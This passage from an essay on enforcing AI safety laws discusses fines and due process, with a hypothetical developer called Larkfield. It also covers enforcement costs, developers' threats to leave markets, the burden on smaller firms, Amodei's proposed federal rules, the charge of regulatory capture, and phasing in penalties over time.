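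A developer fined $600 million for a late model report could make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had hidden a dangerous incident, because officials could have used the information to prevent harm. A daily fine is easier to defend than a single large one, since it grows only while the company refuses to comply. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies, but California's courts check whether penalties against companies are proportionate.

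Heavy daily fines can also frighten a company out of going to court. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had set railway rates with penalties so severe that no railway could risk breaking the rules to test them. The Supreme Court held that this denied the railways a fair chance to challenge the rates. Larkfield might honestly believe that its incident did not qualify for a report, but be unable to risk $1 million a day to find out. A law could let Larkfield ask a judge before day 15 whether it must report, and stop the fine from growing while the judge considers a reasonable objection.

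A company must also have a fair hearing before it permanently loses property or money. The timing and extent of the hearing depend on what the company stands to lose, the risk of error and the urgency of the government's interest. In an emergency, officials can often act first if a prompt hearing follows. Larkfield would have 44 days to contest the suspension before it began, which is probably enough. SB 53 largely avoids the issue for fines by requiring the Attorney General to sue for them. If a federal agency tried to impose large penalties itself, they could be challenged under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties.

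### Staff, markets and smaller companies

Each step up the pyramid needs more staff. One official can send a letter about a missing report, but a contested suspension takes lawyers and people who understand the model. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department requested money from that law's enforcement fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013. States also have to pay to defend their laws, and to cover the other side's legal fees if they lose cases like X's.

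Developers can threaten to withhold models from a place with heavy penalties, and the threat is more believable when the market is small. If Larkfield earns 20% of its $20 billion revenue in the EU, leaving would cost it $4 billion a year in sales, far more than a single fine of $600 million. If it earns 1% in a small American state, the same fine would be three times its annual sales there, and it might well leave. A small state should therefore base its fines on local revenue or adopt the same penalties as its neighbours. A developer would gain less by moving its head office, since a state can regulate models that companies offer to its residents from elsewhere.

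Regulation can also favour large companies, mainly because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. If audits and monitoring cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold but 0.025% for Larkfield. When OpenAI opposed stricter state rules in 2025, its letter to Newsom, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warned that large firms can absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Turnover-based fines treat companies of different sizes more equally, but they don't reduce the fixed cost of complying. Exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties reduces that cost for them.

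### Amodei, Sacks and the case for light penalties

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a much tougher federal law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

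Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a new competitor, and it knows more about frontier models than the officials who would write the rules. But the waiting period would first slow whichever developer had the strongest model, which might be Anthropic, and give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's motives also don't determine whether the rules would be good for the public.

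The details of the law would be better evidence about capture than Amodei's motives are. If developers choose their own evaluators, or if the rules also cover companies far from the frontier, Sacks's charge becomes much stronger. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation. An AI law could let such groups see the evidence behind decisions and go to court if officials ignored a breach.

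There is also a serious case for keeping penalties light at first. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Regulators are still working out how detailed a framework should be and which incidents matter, and developers can't reliably follow rules that officials don't yet understand. Heavy fines at this stage could make companies write less and argue over wording.

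But this learning period can't last long. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' code. A law could start with low fines for vague frameworks and honest errors, then raise them on a fixed date, such as two years after it takes effect. The full penalty for deliberately hiding an incident should apply from the first day, because officials can't learn from incidents they never hear about.
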